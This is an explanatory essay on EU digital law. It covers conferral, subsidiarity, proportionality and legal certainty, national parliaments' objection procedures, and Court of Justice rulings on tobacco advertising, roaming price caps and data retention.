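# Subsidiarity, proportionality and legal certainty in EU digital law, and the dispute over national sovereignty

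## The tests an EU law must pass, and who applies them

The European Union (EU) makes law for 27 member states. Over the past two decades, much of that law has dealt with digital matters, from roaming charges and personal data to online platforms and artificial intelligence. Each time, governments, parliaments and companies have argued about whether the EU had the power to act and how much it left for the states to decide. They base their arguments on a few legal tests that come from the EU's founding treaties and its courts.

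The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes new laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend and adopt them. All three must respect the tests. National parliaments can object to a draft on subsidiarity grounds. After adoption, the Court of Justice of the European Union can annul a law that fails any of the tests. Some national constitutional courts also claim the right to decide for themselves whether an EU body has exceeded its powers (ultra vires review).

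The tests come in an order:

1. Does a treaty article give the EU the power to make this law? The rule that it must is conferral, and the article is the law's legal basis.
2. Should the EU use that power, or can the member states manage well enough without it? This is subsidiarity.
3. Does the law go further than its aim requires? This is proportionality.
4. Can the people and companies that the law binds tell what they have to do? This is legal certainty.

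An EU law fails the first test if it has no legal basis, however useful it may be. If it has one, it can still fail on subsidiarity, proportionality or legal certainty. Governments that go to court often plead several of these grounds at once, which makes it easy to lose track of which one their case depends on.

### Conferral and the legal basis

The EU's basic rules are in two treaties, one that sets out the principles and a much longer one that lists the powers. Under Article 5(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), the EU acts "only within the limits of the competences conferred upon it". A "competence" is a power to act, and any competence the treaties do not give the EU stays with the member states.

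The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the EU's powers. In a few fields, such as the customs union and trade policy, only the EU may legislate. In a larger group, including the internal market, consumer protection and transport, the EU and the member states share the power. In a third group, including health, culture and education, the EU may only support what the states do.

"Digital policy" is in none of these groups, so whoever drafts a digital law has to attach it to something that is. The usual choice is Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national rules, or replace them with common ones, for the sake of the internal market. Article 16, on personal data, is the other common choice. The choice has to follow the main aim and content of the proposal, as the Commission acknowledges in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles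 of subsidiarity* (2026). But a law often has more than one aim, and much of the quarrel over EU digital law is about which aim is the main one.

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect the member states' "national identities" and their "essential State functions". It ends with the sentence that governments quote most: "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State." The scope of this exception is much less clear than its wording suggests when a government, in the name of security, orders a private phone company to do something that EU law regulates.

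The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal force as the treaties, but under Article 6 of the Treaty on European Union it does not extend the EU's powers "in any way". For example, the Charter's right to privacy can limit an EU law on data, but it cannot give the EU the power to make one.

### Two meanings of complementarity

"Complementarity" has two quite different meanings in this debate. In its strict sense, it is a limit on EU power. Article 6 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) lists the fields where the EU may act only "to support, coordinate or supplement the actions of the Member States": human health, industry, culture, tourism, education and sport, civil protection, and administrative cooperation. The EU may fund, advise and coordinate, but it may not use its powers in those fields to harmonise national laws.

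The limit applies to a law's legal basis rather than its subject, so a law that touches health can still harmonise national rules if it rests on another article. For example, the European Health Data Space Regulation gives patients access to their electronic health records across borders and opens health data to researchers. Anna Fiorentini, a legal scholar at Bologna, argues in *Stretching Constitutional Boundaries* (2026) that the regulation's main purpose is better health care. Yet the EU based it on Articles 114 and 16, which she calls a "strong" legal basis, and left out Article 168, the treaty's health article.

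Her best evidence is the Commission's own statement, in its preparatory papers, that the health article would have offered "a more limited scope for Union intervention". The EU's 2011 directive on patients' rights in cross-border care also supports her argument. It rested partly on Article 168, and on digital matters it produced little more than a voluntary network and some guidelines.

But Fiorentini accepts that the regulation serves the market and data protection. Without it, makers of health-record software would face a different certification scheme in each country; the regulation instead requires a single self-certification. Nothing in the treaties forbids a market law from also benefiting health. Her broader complaint is that judges have read the two articles so generously that the EU can, in practice, set the limits of its own power. Because every field of policy now involves data,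 she argues, Article 16 in particular could justify EU action almost anywhere.

No member state contested the legal basis in the Council or in court. Fiorentini takes this silence as a tacit endorsement that makes it easier to stretch a legal basis next time. The governments would also have been likely to stay silent if they simply wanted the law. But their consent cannot replace a missing legal basis, because the states agreed in the treaties to change the EU's powers by treaty amendment.

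In its second sense, complementarity is a claim about how laws fit together. The drafters of a new EU law commonly write in its preamble that it complements existing laws and duplicates none of them. The health data regulation, again, builds on rights that people already have under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, such as the right to obtain a copy of their data. Such a claim helps courts and companies read two laws together, but a lack of complementarity is not a separate ground for annulment. The Court can annul a law only for lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or of a rule of law relating to their application, or misuse of powers. A company that objects to an overlap between two EU laws must therefore argue one of these grounds, for example by showing that the laws impose contradictory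 duties (legal certainty) or that the double burden serves no purpose (proportionality).

### Subsidiarity, and two kinds of proportionality

Subsidiarity applies only where the EU lacks exclusive power, as is the case in nearly all digital law. Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, a proposal must meet two conditions. First, its aims "cannot be sufficiently achieved by the Member States", including by their regions and municipalities. Second, the EU can achieve those aims better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

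The Commission used the usual reasoning to support a 2024 proposal on river information services, the data systems that guide ships on inland waterways. It argued that more than 75% of inland navigation in the EU crosses a border and that separate national systems would fragment the market. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) records that the Swedish parliament still objected. A cross-border element is nearly always enough to make this argument possible, but how convincing the argument is varies by degree. This is one reason why subsidiarity tends to work better as a question for politicians than as a rule for judges.

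Proportionality comes next, and the word covers two tests that are easy to run together.

The proportionality test concerns how much the EU does and how much it leaves to others. Under Article 5(4), neither the "content" nor the "form" of EU action may "exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". The EU should not pass a binding law if a recommendation would be enough, or fix every detail if setting a minimum would achieve its aim. The test primarily protects national governments, but it also protects the businesses and citizens who bear the burden of EU action.

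The proportionality test has some force, though how strictly judges apply it is complicated. In October 2024 the Court annulled an EU rule that required vehicles in international road transport to return to a centre in their company's home state every eight weeks. Parliament and Council had added the rule during their negotiations and could not show the Court the basic data behind it, so the Court did not have to decide whether the rule itself was excessive.

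The other test protects people's fundamental rights. Article 52 of the Charter restricts how far a law may limit such a right, and courts check this in steps. Jan Czarnocki, a researcher in technology law at KU Leuven, sets out four in *Between Rights, Interests, and Risk* (2024). The measure must pursue a legitimate aim, be suited to achieving it, do no more harm than any available alternative that would achieve it, and bring a benefit that outweighs the harm to the right. This last step requires a value judgment, however carefully a court presents it.

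One of his examples is the *Schecke* case of 2010, about EU rules under which the authorities published the names of people who received EU funds, and the amounts they received, on a public website. The aim was legitimate, since taxpayers have an interest in knowing where the money goes, and publication clearly served it. But the Court allows limits on privacy only where they are strictly necessary, and publishing every recipient's details without distinction went beyond that.

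An EU law can pass one of these tests and fail the other. It may leave governments wide discretion but let them intrude too far on private life, or it may protect privacy well but restrict national powers more than necessary. A government and a privacy group may therefore both call an EU law "disproportionate" but want opposite remedies. The Charter also binds member states when they implement EU law, so a national measure can fail the rights test too.

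### Legal certainty

The Court of Justice developed legal certainty as a general principle of EU law, one of the unwritten rules that rank above ordinary legislation. Article 5 does not mention it. The principle requires rules to be clear and precise, and those they bind must be able to foresee their effects. A court can annul a measure that breaches the principle, or interpret an unclear rule in favour of the person subject to it.

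In debates about digital law, people invoke legal certainty for two nearly opposite purposes. The Commission and many companies use it to argue for having an EU law at all. A firm that sells the same app in 27 countries would rather follow one set of rules than 27, and investors price in the risk of national rules that change after each election. In April 2024 the European Council of national leaders asked that EU regulation "ensure legal certainty and predictability" and, in the same passage, that the Commission prevent over-regulation.

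Opponents of a given law use the same principle to attack it as vague. Czarnocki, who does not oppose EU digital law, makes this criticism more generally. He argues that new laws arrive so fast that the parties in a given case lack a clear sense of their rights and duties. Most of these laws also pursue two conflicting aims of equal rank, protecting rights and protecting economic interests, without settling which should prevail. Many take a risk-based approach, in which companies themselves assess how dangerous their product is and what follows from that.

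His remedy is to let judges weigh the interests case by case, with open reasoning that others can challenge. He concedes that such weighing seldom produces answers that hold for the next case. An answer that arrives after five years of litigation also gives a company lawyer little guidance on how the company should act.

Both sides can be right about the same law, because it can replace separate national rulebooks with a single one that is still unclear. If the text is vague, 27 national authorities may each read it differently, and companies then lose the uniformity that was the reason for having an EU law.

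### What a law leaves to the member states

The form of an EU law affects national power, though somewhat less than people tend to assume. Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012), on EUR-Lex, defines the two main forms, the regulation and the directive. A regulation is "directly applicable in all Member States", so it binds companies and citizens without a national law to implement it. A directive binds each state only "as to the result to be achieved" and leaves "the choice of form and methods" to the national authorities, who write it into their own law.

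Whether a member state may have stricter rules than an EU law depends on the type of harmonisation. Minimum harmonisation allows this because the EU law sets only a minimum standard. Under full harmonisation, a state may not keep or adopt stricter rules on the matters the law covers.

Suppose the EU decides that app stores must answer users' complaints within 14 days. A regulation would bind the app stores directly, while a directive would require each national parliament to pass a law containing the deadline. If France wanted a seven-day deadline, it could set one under minimum harmonisation but not under full harmonisation. Full harmonisation would take away the French parliament's power to decide how fast app stores must answer complaints, a loss that lawyers call pre-emption. France could still tax app stores or regulate anything else about them that the EU law does not cover. Many disputes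 about pre-emption are therefore about what a law covers, and the text is often less clear about this than its supporters promised.

A regulation may harmonise only partly, leaving whole questions to national law, and a directive may harmonise fully, forbidding any departure from its terms. The choice between them is still politically contested. The French Senate's European affairs committee has complained of a growing preference for regulations over directives, and the Commission replied that it assesses the choice for every proposal as part of proportionality.

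Under the pre-emption rule in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, member states may legislate in shared fields only to the extent that the EU has not. If the EU repeals its law, the power returns to the states, but this seldom happens. A detailed enough EU law can prevent the states from legislating almost entirely. Fiorentini reports that some scholars already regard data protection as an exclusive EU power "by exercise", if not by nature, because the GDPR regulates the subject almost exhaustively.

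### How national parliaments can object

National parliaments lose the most when the EU pre-empts national law, since legislating is their job. Since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in 2009, they have had their own procedure for defending that role. *Protocol (No 2) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2016), which is annexed to the treaties and available on EUR-Lex, sets out the rules.

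The Commission must consult widely before it proposes a law, except in cases of exceptional urgency, and must give reasons for the proposal. The proposal should include a detailed statement on subsidiarity and proportionality, with some assessment of the financial impact. The Commission must support its case for EU action with qualitative indicators and, "wherever possible", quantitative ones.

The Commission sends the draft to every national parliament at the same time as to the European Parliament and the Council. Once the national parliaments have it in all the official languages, they have eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion, a formal statement of why they believe the draft breaches subsidiarity. Waiting for all the language versions can give them much more time to examine the draft. For one proposal of 16 July 2025, the Commission opened the procedure only on 4 September, and the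 eight weeks ran to 30 October, so the parliaments had about 15 weeks from the date of the proposal (European Commission, *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2) to the Treaty on European Union*, 2025). The Commission also does not count the days between 20 December and 10 January towards the eight weeks.

Each national parliament has two votes. Where it has two chambers, as in France or Italy, each chamber has one. The 27 member states' parliaments therefore have 54 votes, and three thresholds are based on that total.

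The ordinary threshold, known as the "yellow card", is one third, or 18 votes. If it is reached, the Commission must review its draft. It may then keep, amend or withdraw the draft, but it must give reasons for its decision.

The threshold for proposals on police cooperation and criminal justice is one quarter of the 54 votes, rounded up to 14. The consequences are the same as for the ordinary yellow card.

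The stronger procedure, the "orange card", needs a simple majority of the votes, or 28. It applies only to laws that the European Parliament and the Council adopt together under the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission must again review its proposal, and if it decides to keep it, it must defend it in a reasoned opinion. Parliament and Council must then consider whether the proposal complies with subsidiarity before they finish their first reading. Either can stop the proposal at that point, the Council by a majority of 55% of its members (15 of the 27 states) and the Parliament by a majority of the votes cast.

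No proposal has ever drawn an orange card, and only three had drawn a yellow one by November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). None of the three concerned digital law:

- In 2012 the parliaments objected to a regulation on the right to strike and its relation to the freedom to do business across borders. The Commission withdrew it.
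- In 2013 they objected to the creation of a European Public Prosecutor's Office. The plan survived in a reduced form, and 20 member states went ahead with the office among themselves in 2017.
- In 2016 parliaments from 11 member states objected to new rules on workers whom their employers post to another country. The EU adopted the directive in 2018, and the Parliament's own verdict is that this yellow card had no effect.

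There was no fourth yellow card in 2025. National parliaments issued 18 reasoned opinions that year, and no proposal attracted more than two, according to IPEX, the platform on which they exchange EU documents. The most votes against any proposal was four, cast by the Hungarian and Slovak parliaments against the phase-out of Russian gas imports. InfoEUROPA's *Subsidiariedad y relaciones con los Parlamentos nacionales 2025* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia's European documentation centre, reports that the Commission published its report on 2025 only on 26 November 2026. An official count for 2026 may therefore be a year away.

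The parliaments also use the procedure less than they did. By the European Commission's figures, they sent 84 reasoned opinions in 2013, 65 in 2016, none in 2019 and 14 in 2024, six of them from Sweden. To reach 18 votes, nine full parliaments must separately raise the same objection within eight weeks. Many now prefer an informal exchange with the Commission called political dialogue, to which IPEX counted 377 contributions in 2025. The Commission has promised a joint reply to objections at a lower threshold of seven votes, but maintains that a formal change to the procedure would require a treaty change.

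Parliaments also often raise objections that the procedure does not cover. In November 2024 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, held that the protocol gives national parliaments a role on subsidiarity but not on proportionality; an appeal was pending in September 2025. The proposal that drew the most reasoned opinions in 2024 was for a common way to calculate the taxable income of large companies. It drew three, which carried six votes in total. In all three, the parliaments argued that the EU had no competence over direct taxation. That is an objection to the legal basis, and if it is right, the question of subsidiarity does not arise.

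Under Article 8 of the protocol, a member state can bring a court action for breach of subsidiarity on behalf of its parliament or a single chamber, even after the parliament's political objections have failed. The European Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local and regional politicians, can also bring an action against laws on which the treaties require the EU to consult it. The European Parliament counted two court cases arising from the whole procedure, and the Court found no breach in either. In 2024 the French National Assembly became the first national chamber to use Article 8, asking the Court to annul a regulation on asylum and migration. That case was still pending in September 2025.

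## Roaming price caps: how the Court of Justice reviews EU digital law

Two rulings of the Court of Justice largely determine how a challenge to an EU digital law will go. In 2000 the Court annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because the EU had no power to adopt it. That ruling set the limits of Article 114, the legal basis for most EU digital laws today. In *Vodafone* (2010), the Court applied those limits to price caps on mobile phone calls abroad and upheld the caps on every ground.

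### The tobacco ruling and the limits of Article 114

In 1998 the EU adopted a directive that banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. Its main legal basis was what is now Article 114 (then Article 100a, and Article 95 by the time of the roaming case). Germany asked the Court to annul the directive, arguing that its real aim was public health, where the treaty ruled out harmonisation, and that there was hardly any cross-border trade for it to help. Posters and cinema spots stay in one country, and by Germany's figures well under 5% of magazines went to other member states.

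In *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court agreed with Germany about the legal basis. Article 114 does not give the EU "a general power to regulate the internal market", which would contradict the principle of conferral. A law based on it must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for that market. Differences between national laws are not enough to justify such a law, even when combined with an abstract risk that they will hamper trade or distort competition. National laws differ on almost everything, so if this were enough, courts could not meaningfully review whether a law has a proper legal basis.

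The EU can meet the requirement in two ways. It can remove obstacles to trade between member states, including future ones if they are likely to arise and the law is designed to prevent them. Or it can remove appreciable distortions of competition.

The Court then found that no member state was blocking foreign magazines that carried cigarette advertisements, but that such obstacles would probably arise because national laws were getting stricter. The EU could therefore have banned tobacco advertising in the press. The same argument did not apply to posters, parasols, ashtrays and cinema spots, because banning a cigarette logo on a café's ashtrays does not help trade in ashtrays. The directive also let states keep stricter rules and had no clause guaranteeing that products that complied with it could circulate freely.

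The Court also largely rejected the competition argument. Advertising agencies in lenient countries had an advantage, but the Court considered its effects "remote and indirect". Differences in sponsorship rules had caused some sports events to move between countries, which might have justified a ban on certain kinds of sponsorship but not on all tobacco advertising. The Court annulled the whole directive because saving the lawful parts would have meant rewriting it. It did not examine Germany's other pleas, which included subsidiarity and proportionality. *Case C-380/03, Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament and Council* (2007), a law-journal article on a later tobacco case, describes this as the first time the Court had annulled a directive because the EU had exceeded its power to harmonise national laws.

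The ruling restricts the EU less than it might seem to, because the Court also held that once a law meets the conditions of Article 114, public health may be "a decisive factor" in its content. By the same logic, a digital law that removes real obstacles to trade can also protect children or consumers, and those aims can shape most of its content. The EU later adopted a narrower ban on tobacco advertising, which the Court upheld in 2006 against a second German challenge.

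### The caps and the operators' case against them

When a customer of a French network phones home from Spain, a Spanish network carries the call. The Spanish network charges the French one a wholesale price, and the French network charges its customer a retail price. When the EU adopted its roaming regulation in 2007, the average retail price of a roaming call was €1.15 a minute, more than five times what it cost to provide the wholesale service.

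The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 717/2007* (2007) capped both retail and wholesale roaming prices. Operators had to offer their customers a "Eurotariff" of no more than 49 cents a minute for calls they made abroad and 24 cents for calls they received, before VAT. These caps were to fall to 43 and 19 cents by 2009. The regulation capped the average wholesale price between two operators at 30 cents a minute at first and 26 cents by 2009. Operators also had to tell customers what roaming would cost. The regulation was due to expire on 30 June 2010.

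Four large operators, Vodafone, Telefónica O2, T-Mobile and Orange, challenged the regulation before the High Court of England and Wales. A national court cannot declare an EU law invalid, so the High Court referred the question to the Court of Justice. As Agence Europe reported in *Community had right to cap roaming call prices*, the operators argued that Article 95 did not allow the EU to cap prices in a competitive market and that, even if it did, the retail caps breached proportionality and subsidiarity. Vodafone warned that operators might make up their losses by charging users to receive calls.

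The operators also argued that the EU could have capped only wholesale prices and let competition bring retail prices down, with national regulators stepping in wherever competition failed.

### Legal basis: laws that did not exist yet

The Court based its answer on national laws that it expected member states to pass. As the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), a press release on the judgment, high roaming prices had been a persistent problem, attempts to lower them under the existing rules had failed, and member states were under pressure to act. They therefore seemed likely to adopt differing measures to lower retail prices without affecting wholesale prices.

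If France had capped the retail price of roaming calls at 40 cents a minute while Spanish networks still charged French operators 50 cents, a French operator would have lost 10 cents on every minute. The French regulator could not have lowered the Spanish charge, because it has no authority over Spanish networks. The Court found that national retail caps like this could have significantly distorted competition and disrupted the roaming market, and that preventing this was a proper use of Article 95.

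The reasoning fits the tobacco ruling, which allowed the EU to prevent likely obstacles. The barrister Paul Stanley, writing in Solicitors Journal, nevertheless saw a broader power in it, because the EU need not wait for the states to legislate. He noted that the risk of inconsistent national rules must reach an "ill-defined" threshold of probability. This matters for digital law because almost any new technology that worries voters will prompt a bill in at least one of 27 parliaments.

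Miguel Poiares Maduro, the case's Advocate General, reached the same result by different reasoning. An Advocate General is an independent member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide. The Court of Justice summarised Maduro's opinion in *Conclusions de l'avocat général dans l'affaire C-58/08* (2009). He saw the price itself as the obstacle, because the gap between domestic and roaming prices "could reasonably be regarded as discouraging the use of cross-border services", as quoted by the trade site telecoms.com in *Roaming caps can stick, says key European legal advisor*. National rules did not stop operators from treating cross-border calls worse than domestic ones, and in his view that could justify EU action.

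His argument does not depend on predicting what national parliaments will do, which makes it more straightforward than the Court's. But it may also give the EU more power, because if a company's pricing can be an obstacle to the internal market, the EU can regulate it even where national laws are identical or do not exist.

### Proportionality and the "manifestly inappropriate" standard

The operators' alternative was serious, and how much it counted depended on how closely the Court reviewed the EU legislature's choice. The Court allows the legislature broad discretion where it has to make political, economic and social choices and assess complex evidence. In such cases, the Court annuls a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, not because another measure was possible or better.

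This standard strongly favours the legislature, because a challenger can lose even if its preferred policy is better. The Court only had to decide whether Parliament and the Council had reasonable grounds to doubt that competition would lower retail prices once wholesale prices fell. A strict test of necessity would have required it to decide whether competition would in fact have done so.

Parliament and Council had grounds for capping retail roaming prices as well as wholesale ones. Most people choose a phone contract for the whole package, and roaming is a small part of it, so an operator that kept its roaming prices high would lose few customers. The European group of national regulators had acknowledged the risk that operators would not pass on lower wholesale prices. A wholesale cap alone would also not have benefited consumers directly or immediately.

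The Court requires the legislature to base its choice on objective criteria and to consider whether the aim justifies even substantial losses for some companies. For the roaming caps, the Commission had carried out what the Court called an exhaustive study, comparing caps on wholesale prices, retail prices and both. Parliament and Council could show no such evidence for the vehicle-return rule, which the Court annulled in 2024. A challenger therefore seems to have a better chance by attacking the evidence for a law than by arguing that another policy would have been wiser.

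The time limit also helped the EU. The Court described the caps as exceptional and held that an intervention "limited in time" was proportionate, even if it hurt some operators. By then, however, the EU had extended the regulation to 30 June 2012 and added limits on the price of text messages and data. Further regulations followed, and EU control of roaming prices has so far lasted 19 years. The current regulation, from 2022, bans most retail roaming surcharges and runs until 2032.

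Expiry dates have some value, because each extension needed a new proposal, a new vote and a new justification that someone could have challenged. But a court that relies on an expiry date cannot make the legislature keep to it.

### Subsidiarity: the Court's short answer and Maduro's longer one

The Court's reasoning on subsidiarity took up only a few paragraphs. It reasoned that wholesale and retail prices depend on each other, so lowering retail prices without touching wholesale costs would probably have disrupted the roaming market. Parliament and Council could therefore legitimately conclude that the EU had to deal with both.

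This is a good argument against capping retail prices alone, but a weaker one against the operators' proposal that the EU cap wholesale prices and national regulators deal with retail prices if necessary. Once an EU cap had brought wholesale prices down, a national retail cap need not have squeezed operators' margins. The Court did not examine in any detail whether the states could have regulated retail prices themselves.

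Maduro examined the question more fully. He accepted that judges should not replace the legislature's assessment with their own, but he wanted them to require a reasonable justification for acting at EU level, so that the legislature would take subsidiarity seriously. EU caps on wholesale prices were easy to justify, since no national regulator can control a foreign network, but caps on retail prices were harder because each state can regulate what its own operators charge.

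He found the answer in the cross-border nature of roaming. Roaming was a small part of each domestic phone market, so national regulators had little reason to prioritise it, and national politics tends to neglect cross-border activities. He therefore considered the EU better placed to weigh all the interests. This argument rests on a claim about how national authorities behave, which can be tested and disputed.

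The Court justified the legal basis by finding that member states were under pressure to act and would probably do so. Maduro justified EU action on retail prices partly by arguing that member states had little incentive to act. These arguments seem to conflict, though both may be true if the states that did act would have done so late and only for their own customers. A legislature that relies on both arguments has to explain how they are consistent.

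The wholesale cap took very little power from member states, since none of them could have imposed one on foreign networks. The retail cap took more, because a state could no longer decide for itself what its operators could charge customers abroad. National regulators still supervised the operators, however, and the regulation did not cover domestic call prices.

### A test that almost never bites

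The Court appears never to have annulled an EU law for breach of subsidiarity, either alone or together with another ground. It did not need to rule on the subsidiarity argument in the tobacco case, and it rejected the argument in *Vodafone*. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta reviewed the case law in *Conclusioni dell'avvocata generale Tamara Ćapeta* (2026), the Italian text of an opinion on an asylum law. She cites rulings going back to 1996, and the Court found no breach in any of them.

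One reason is that the Court's argument is circular. In several rulings, many of them on Article 114, it held that harmonisation "presupposes" action by the EU. If a law aims to make national rules the same, the states cannot achieve that separately, because 27 parliaments will not adopt identical texts on their own. Any harmonising law therefore passes the subsidiarity test. Ćapeta agrees with the scholars who say that this leaves the Court's review with no real meaning.

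Two other lines of case law make subsidiarity challenges even harder to win. The Court has accepted laws that did not mention subsidiarity, as long as the reasons for EU action were clear from the text and its context. In 2015 it dismissed a case brought by Estonia, holding that subsidiarity does not protect a state merely because its situation differs from that of other states, even if it is ahead of them. A country with a good digital law therefore cannot use that law to show that the EU should not have acted.

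This restraint has a respectable defence. To decide which level of government can best regulate roaming, judges would have to predict how regulators, companies and customers in every member state will behave. They have no special skill at this, and voters cannot remove them if they get it wrong. Ministers and elected members of the European Parliament have already made the judgment, usually after months of negotiation. Ćapeta quotes a leading textbook on the dilemma that light review deprives the treaty's words of content, while close review requires the Court to rule on a complicated social and economic calculation.

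The defence shows why judges should not choose the policy, but not why they should accept a standard phrase as a reason. It is also a weak answer to a government outvoted in the Council, because subsidiarity is supposed to protect national powers even from a majority of other governments.

### The French National Assembly's action

Ćapeta gave her opinion in Case C-553/24, the National Assembly's action under Article 8 of the subsidiarity protocol. Marine Le Pen and 87 deputies initiated the action. They did not need a majority because the French constitution lets 60 deputies demand one. The government passed the action on to the Court in August 2024 and stressed that the Assembly, not France, was suing.

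The regulation they attacked requires member states to help others that are under migratory pressure. Each state may choose between taking in asylum seekers, paying money and offering other support. The Assembly, which Hungary supported, argued that the regulation intruded on national security and essential state functions and imposed harmful costs. It also argued that nobody had shown relocation to be useful, and that nothing indicated that the states could not have managed the problem themselves.

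Ćapeta advised the Court to hear only the last of these. Whether national security bars the EU from acting is a question of conferral, and cost and usefulness are questions of proportionality. The special action for parliaments covers neither. She acknowledged that a wider reading would give parliamentary minorities better access to the Court, but found that the treaties leave little room for it. If the Court follows her, a parliament that objects to a digital law because it invades national sovereignty could not use this action for its main complaint. It would have to persuade its government to sue, or bring an ordinary action for annulment, which has stricter conditions for access.

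On the remaining claim, she proposed that the Court change how it reviews subsidiarity. She argued that harmonisation is a possible tool and should not count as the aim of a law. The legislature should first establish that barriers to trade or some other problem exist, then show that common rules are the best way to deal with it. In the words of the Court's English press release, the reasons should be "tailor made" for each law, not "formulaic". She would keep the review light, with judges asking only whether the institutions had reached their conclusion rationally, much as Maduro had suggested in the roaming case.

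In the tobacco ruling, the Court held that differences between national laws were not a sufficient legal basis. Ćapeta would apply similar reasoning to subsidiarity, so that the wish to remove such differences would not be enough to justify acting at EU level.

She applied the test leniently herself. She found that the regulation's recital on subsidiarity was largely a standard formula and that the Commission had carried out no impact assessment. But the Commission's proposal gave further reasons, the European Parliament had commissioned a substitute assessment, and policy papers since 1986 had called for a common approach. She concluded that this was enough and that the Court should dismiss the action. She also held that subsidiarity cannot be used to question the legislature's chosen aim. On that approach, a legislature that defines its aim as a compulsory scheme of mutual support among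 states has largely shown that only the EU can achieve it.

An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges. In its press release of 4 June 2026, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24*, the Court said it would give judgment "at a later date". On 20 August, eucrim's page on the proceedings, *Case C-553/24*, still listed only the application and the opinion.

Her test would mean more work when drafting a digital law. For the invented rule that app stores must answer complaints within 14 days, the Commission would have to identify the harm, for example that small developers stay out of some countries because they cannot afford to learn each complaints procedure, or that users get no answer from a store based abroad. It would not be enough to write that national deadlines differ and that only the EU can make them the same. The Commission would also have to explain why a member state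 could not solve the problem with its own law. This would be easier to explain for the foreign store if the user's national regulator had no authority over it, just as a French regulator had none over a Spanish phone network.

Most of the EU's digital laws could probably pass Ćapeta's test. The services they cover are available across borders, and she accepts a strong presumption that EU action adds value where the problem crosses borders. The laws most at risk would be those whose preparatory papers cite "fragmentation" as a problem without showing whom it harms. She asks for reasons specific to each law, but not for each article, so a provision on a matter the states could easily have handled themselves might still survive if the law as a whole is well justified.

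## Data retention: where EU data law meets national security

The Court reviewed the roaming caps lightly, but it is much stricter when a law seriously intrudes on people's private lives. In 2006 the EU adopted a directive that made telecom companies store records of everyone's calls, emails and locations for the police. The Court upheld the directive's legal basis in 2009 but declared the whole directive invalid in 2014. It then held national laws to the same privacy standard, and several governments argued that national security was outside the EU's powers.

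### The 2006 directive and its legal basis

The Data Retention Directive covered traffic data, which show who contacted whom, when and for how long, and location data, which show where a mobile phone was at the time. It did not cover what people said or wrote.

The ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 EU law on privacy in electronic communications, requires companies to erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to transmit a message, unless they need it for billing. Article 15 lets member states make necessary and proportionate exceptions for national security or criminal investigations. After the terrorist attacks in New York, Madrid and London, several states used Article 15 to make companies keep the data, for periods ranging from three months in the Netherlands to four years in Ireland.

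In 2004 France, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom proposed common rules on data retention under the EU's framework for police and criminal justice, which was then separate from its market law. The Commission instead proposed a market directive, based on what is now Article 114, which the Council could adopt by majority. The Council adopted it in February 2006, with Ireland and Slovakia voting against. The directive required member states to make companies keep the data for between six months and two years.

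Ireland asked the Court to annul the directive, arguing that its main aim, and perhaps its only one, was to fight crime. Ireland had a four-year retention period of its own, so it was hardly opposed to surveillance. It wanted the rules adopted under the criminal-justice framework, where each country had a veto, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ explained.

EuGH's *Irland gegen das Europäische Parlament und den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2009), the German text of the judgment, sets out the Court's reasoning. The Court found that storage duties were expensive for companies and differed widely between states, and that more states were likely to introduce them. That met the conditions from the tobacco ruling. The directive also fixed what companies had to store, but let states decide through national law which authorities could see the data and how they could use it. The Court concluded that the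 directive was predominantly about the internal market.

The EU would probably not have harmonised phone companies' storage costs if the police had not wanted the data, but the tobacco ruling allows a market law to also serve other aims.

The judgment supports EU power less than it appears to. The Court stressed that it was choosing between two EU frameworks, not deciding whether the EU had taken a power from the states. It also noted that Ireland had challenged only the legal basis and had not raised privacy. No one tested the directive's statement on subsidiarity, a standard sentence about the "scale and effects" of EU action that Ćapeta would probably call formulaic.

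### Why the directive fell in 2014

*European Court upholds data retention… for the time being*, a comment by the Irish campaign group Digital Rights Ireland, called the government's challenge "a very narrow one". The group had its own case against the directive before the Irish High Court, which agreed in May 2010 to refer it to the Court of Justice, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-293/12, Digital Rights Ireland*. The Austrian Constitutional Court sent similar questions in a case with more than 11,000 applicants. The Charter of Fundamental Rights had become binding in December 2009.

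In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court applied the Charter's proportionality test. It accepted that fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim and that stored data can help. The directive failed because it went further than strictly necessary:

- It covered practically everyone in the EU, including people with no link to crime, and made no exception for professional secrecy.
- It set no objective limit on police access and did not require a court or independent body to approve it.
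- It set the same range of retention periods for all types of data, however useful each type was.

Taken together, such records can reveal where people live, where they go every day and whom they know. The Court therefore gave the EU legislature little discretion.

The two rulings are compatible because having a legal basis and respecting fundamental rights are separate requirements for an EU law. The European Parliament had told the Court in the Irish case that the two issues were unrelated.

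The Data Retention Directive had no rules on police access to the stored data. This helped it before the Court of Justice in 2009, because it made the directive look like a market law, but counted against it in 2014, because an order to store everyone's data needs firm limits on who may see them. Under the old treaties, the drafters could hardly have added such limits without weakening the directive's legal basis. The Treaty of Lisbon has since merged the separate frameworks for market law and police cooperation, so a new EU law could cover both storage and access.

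In February 2010 the Court ruled that Sweden had broken EU law by failing to transpose the directive on time (European Commission, *Data Retention Directive*, internal note, 2010). In 2013 the Court ordered Sweden to pay €3 million for its continued delay, and less than a year later it declared the directive invalid.

### How EU law came to limit national retention laws

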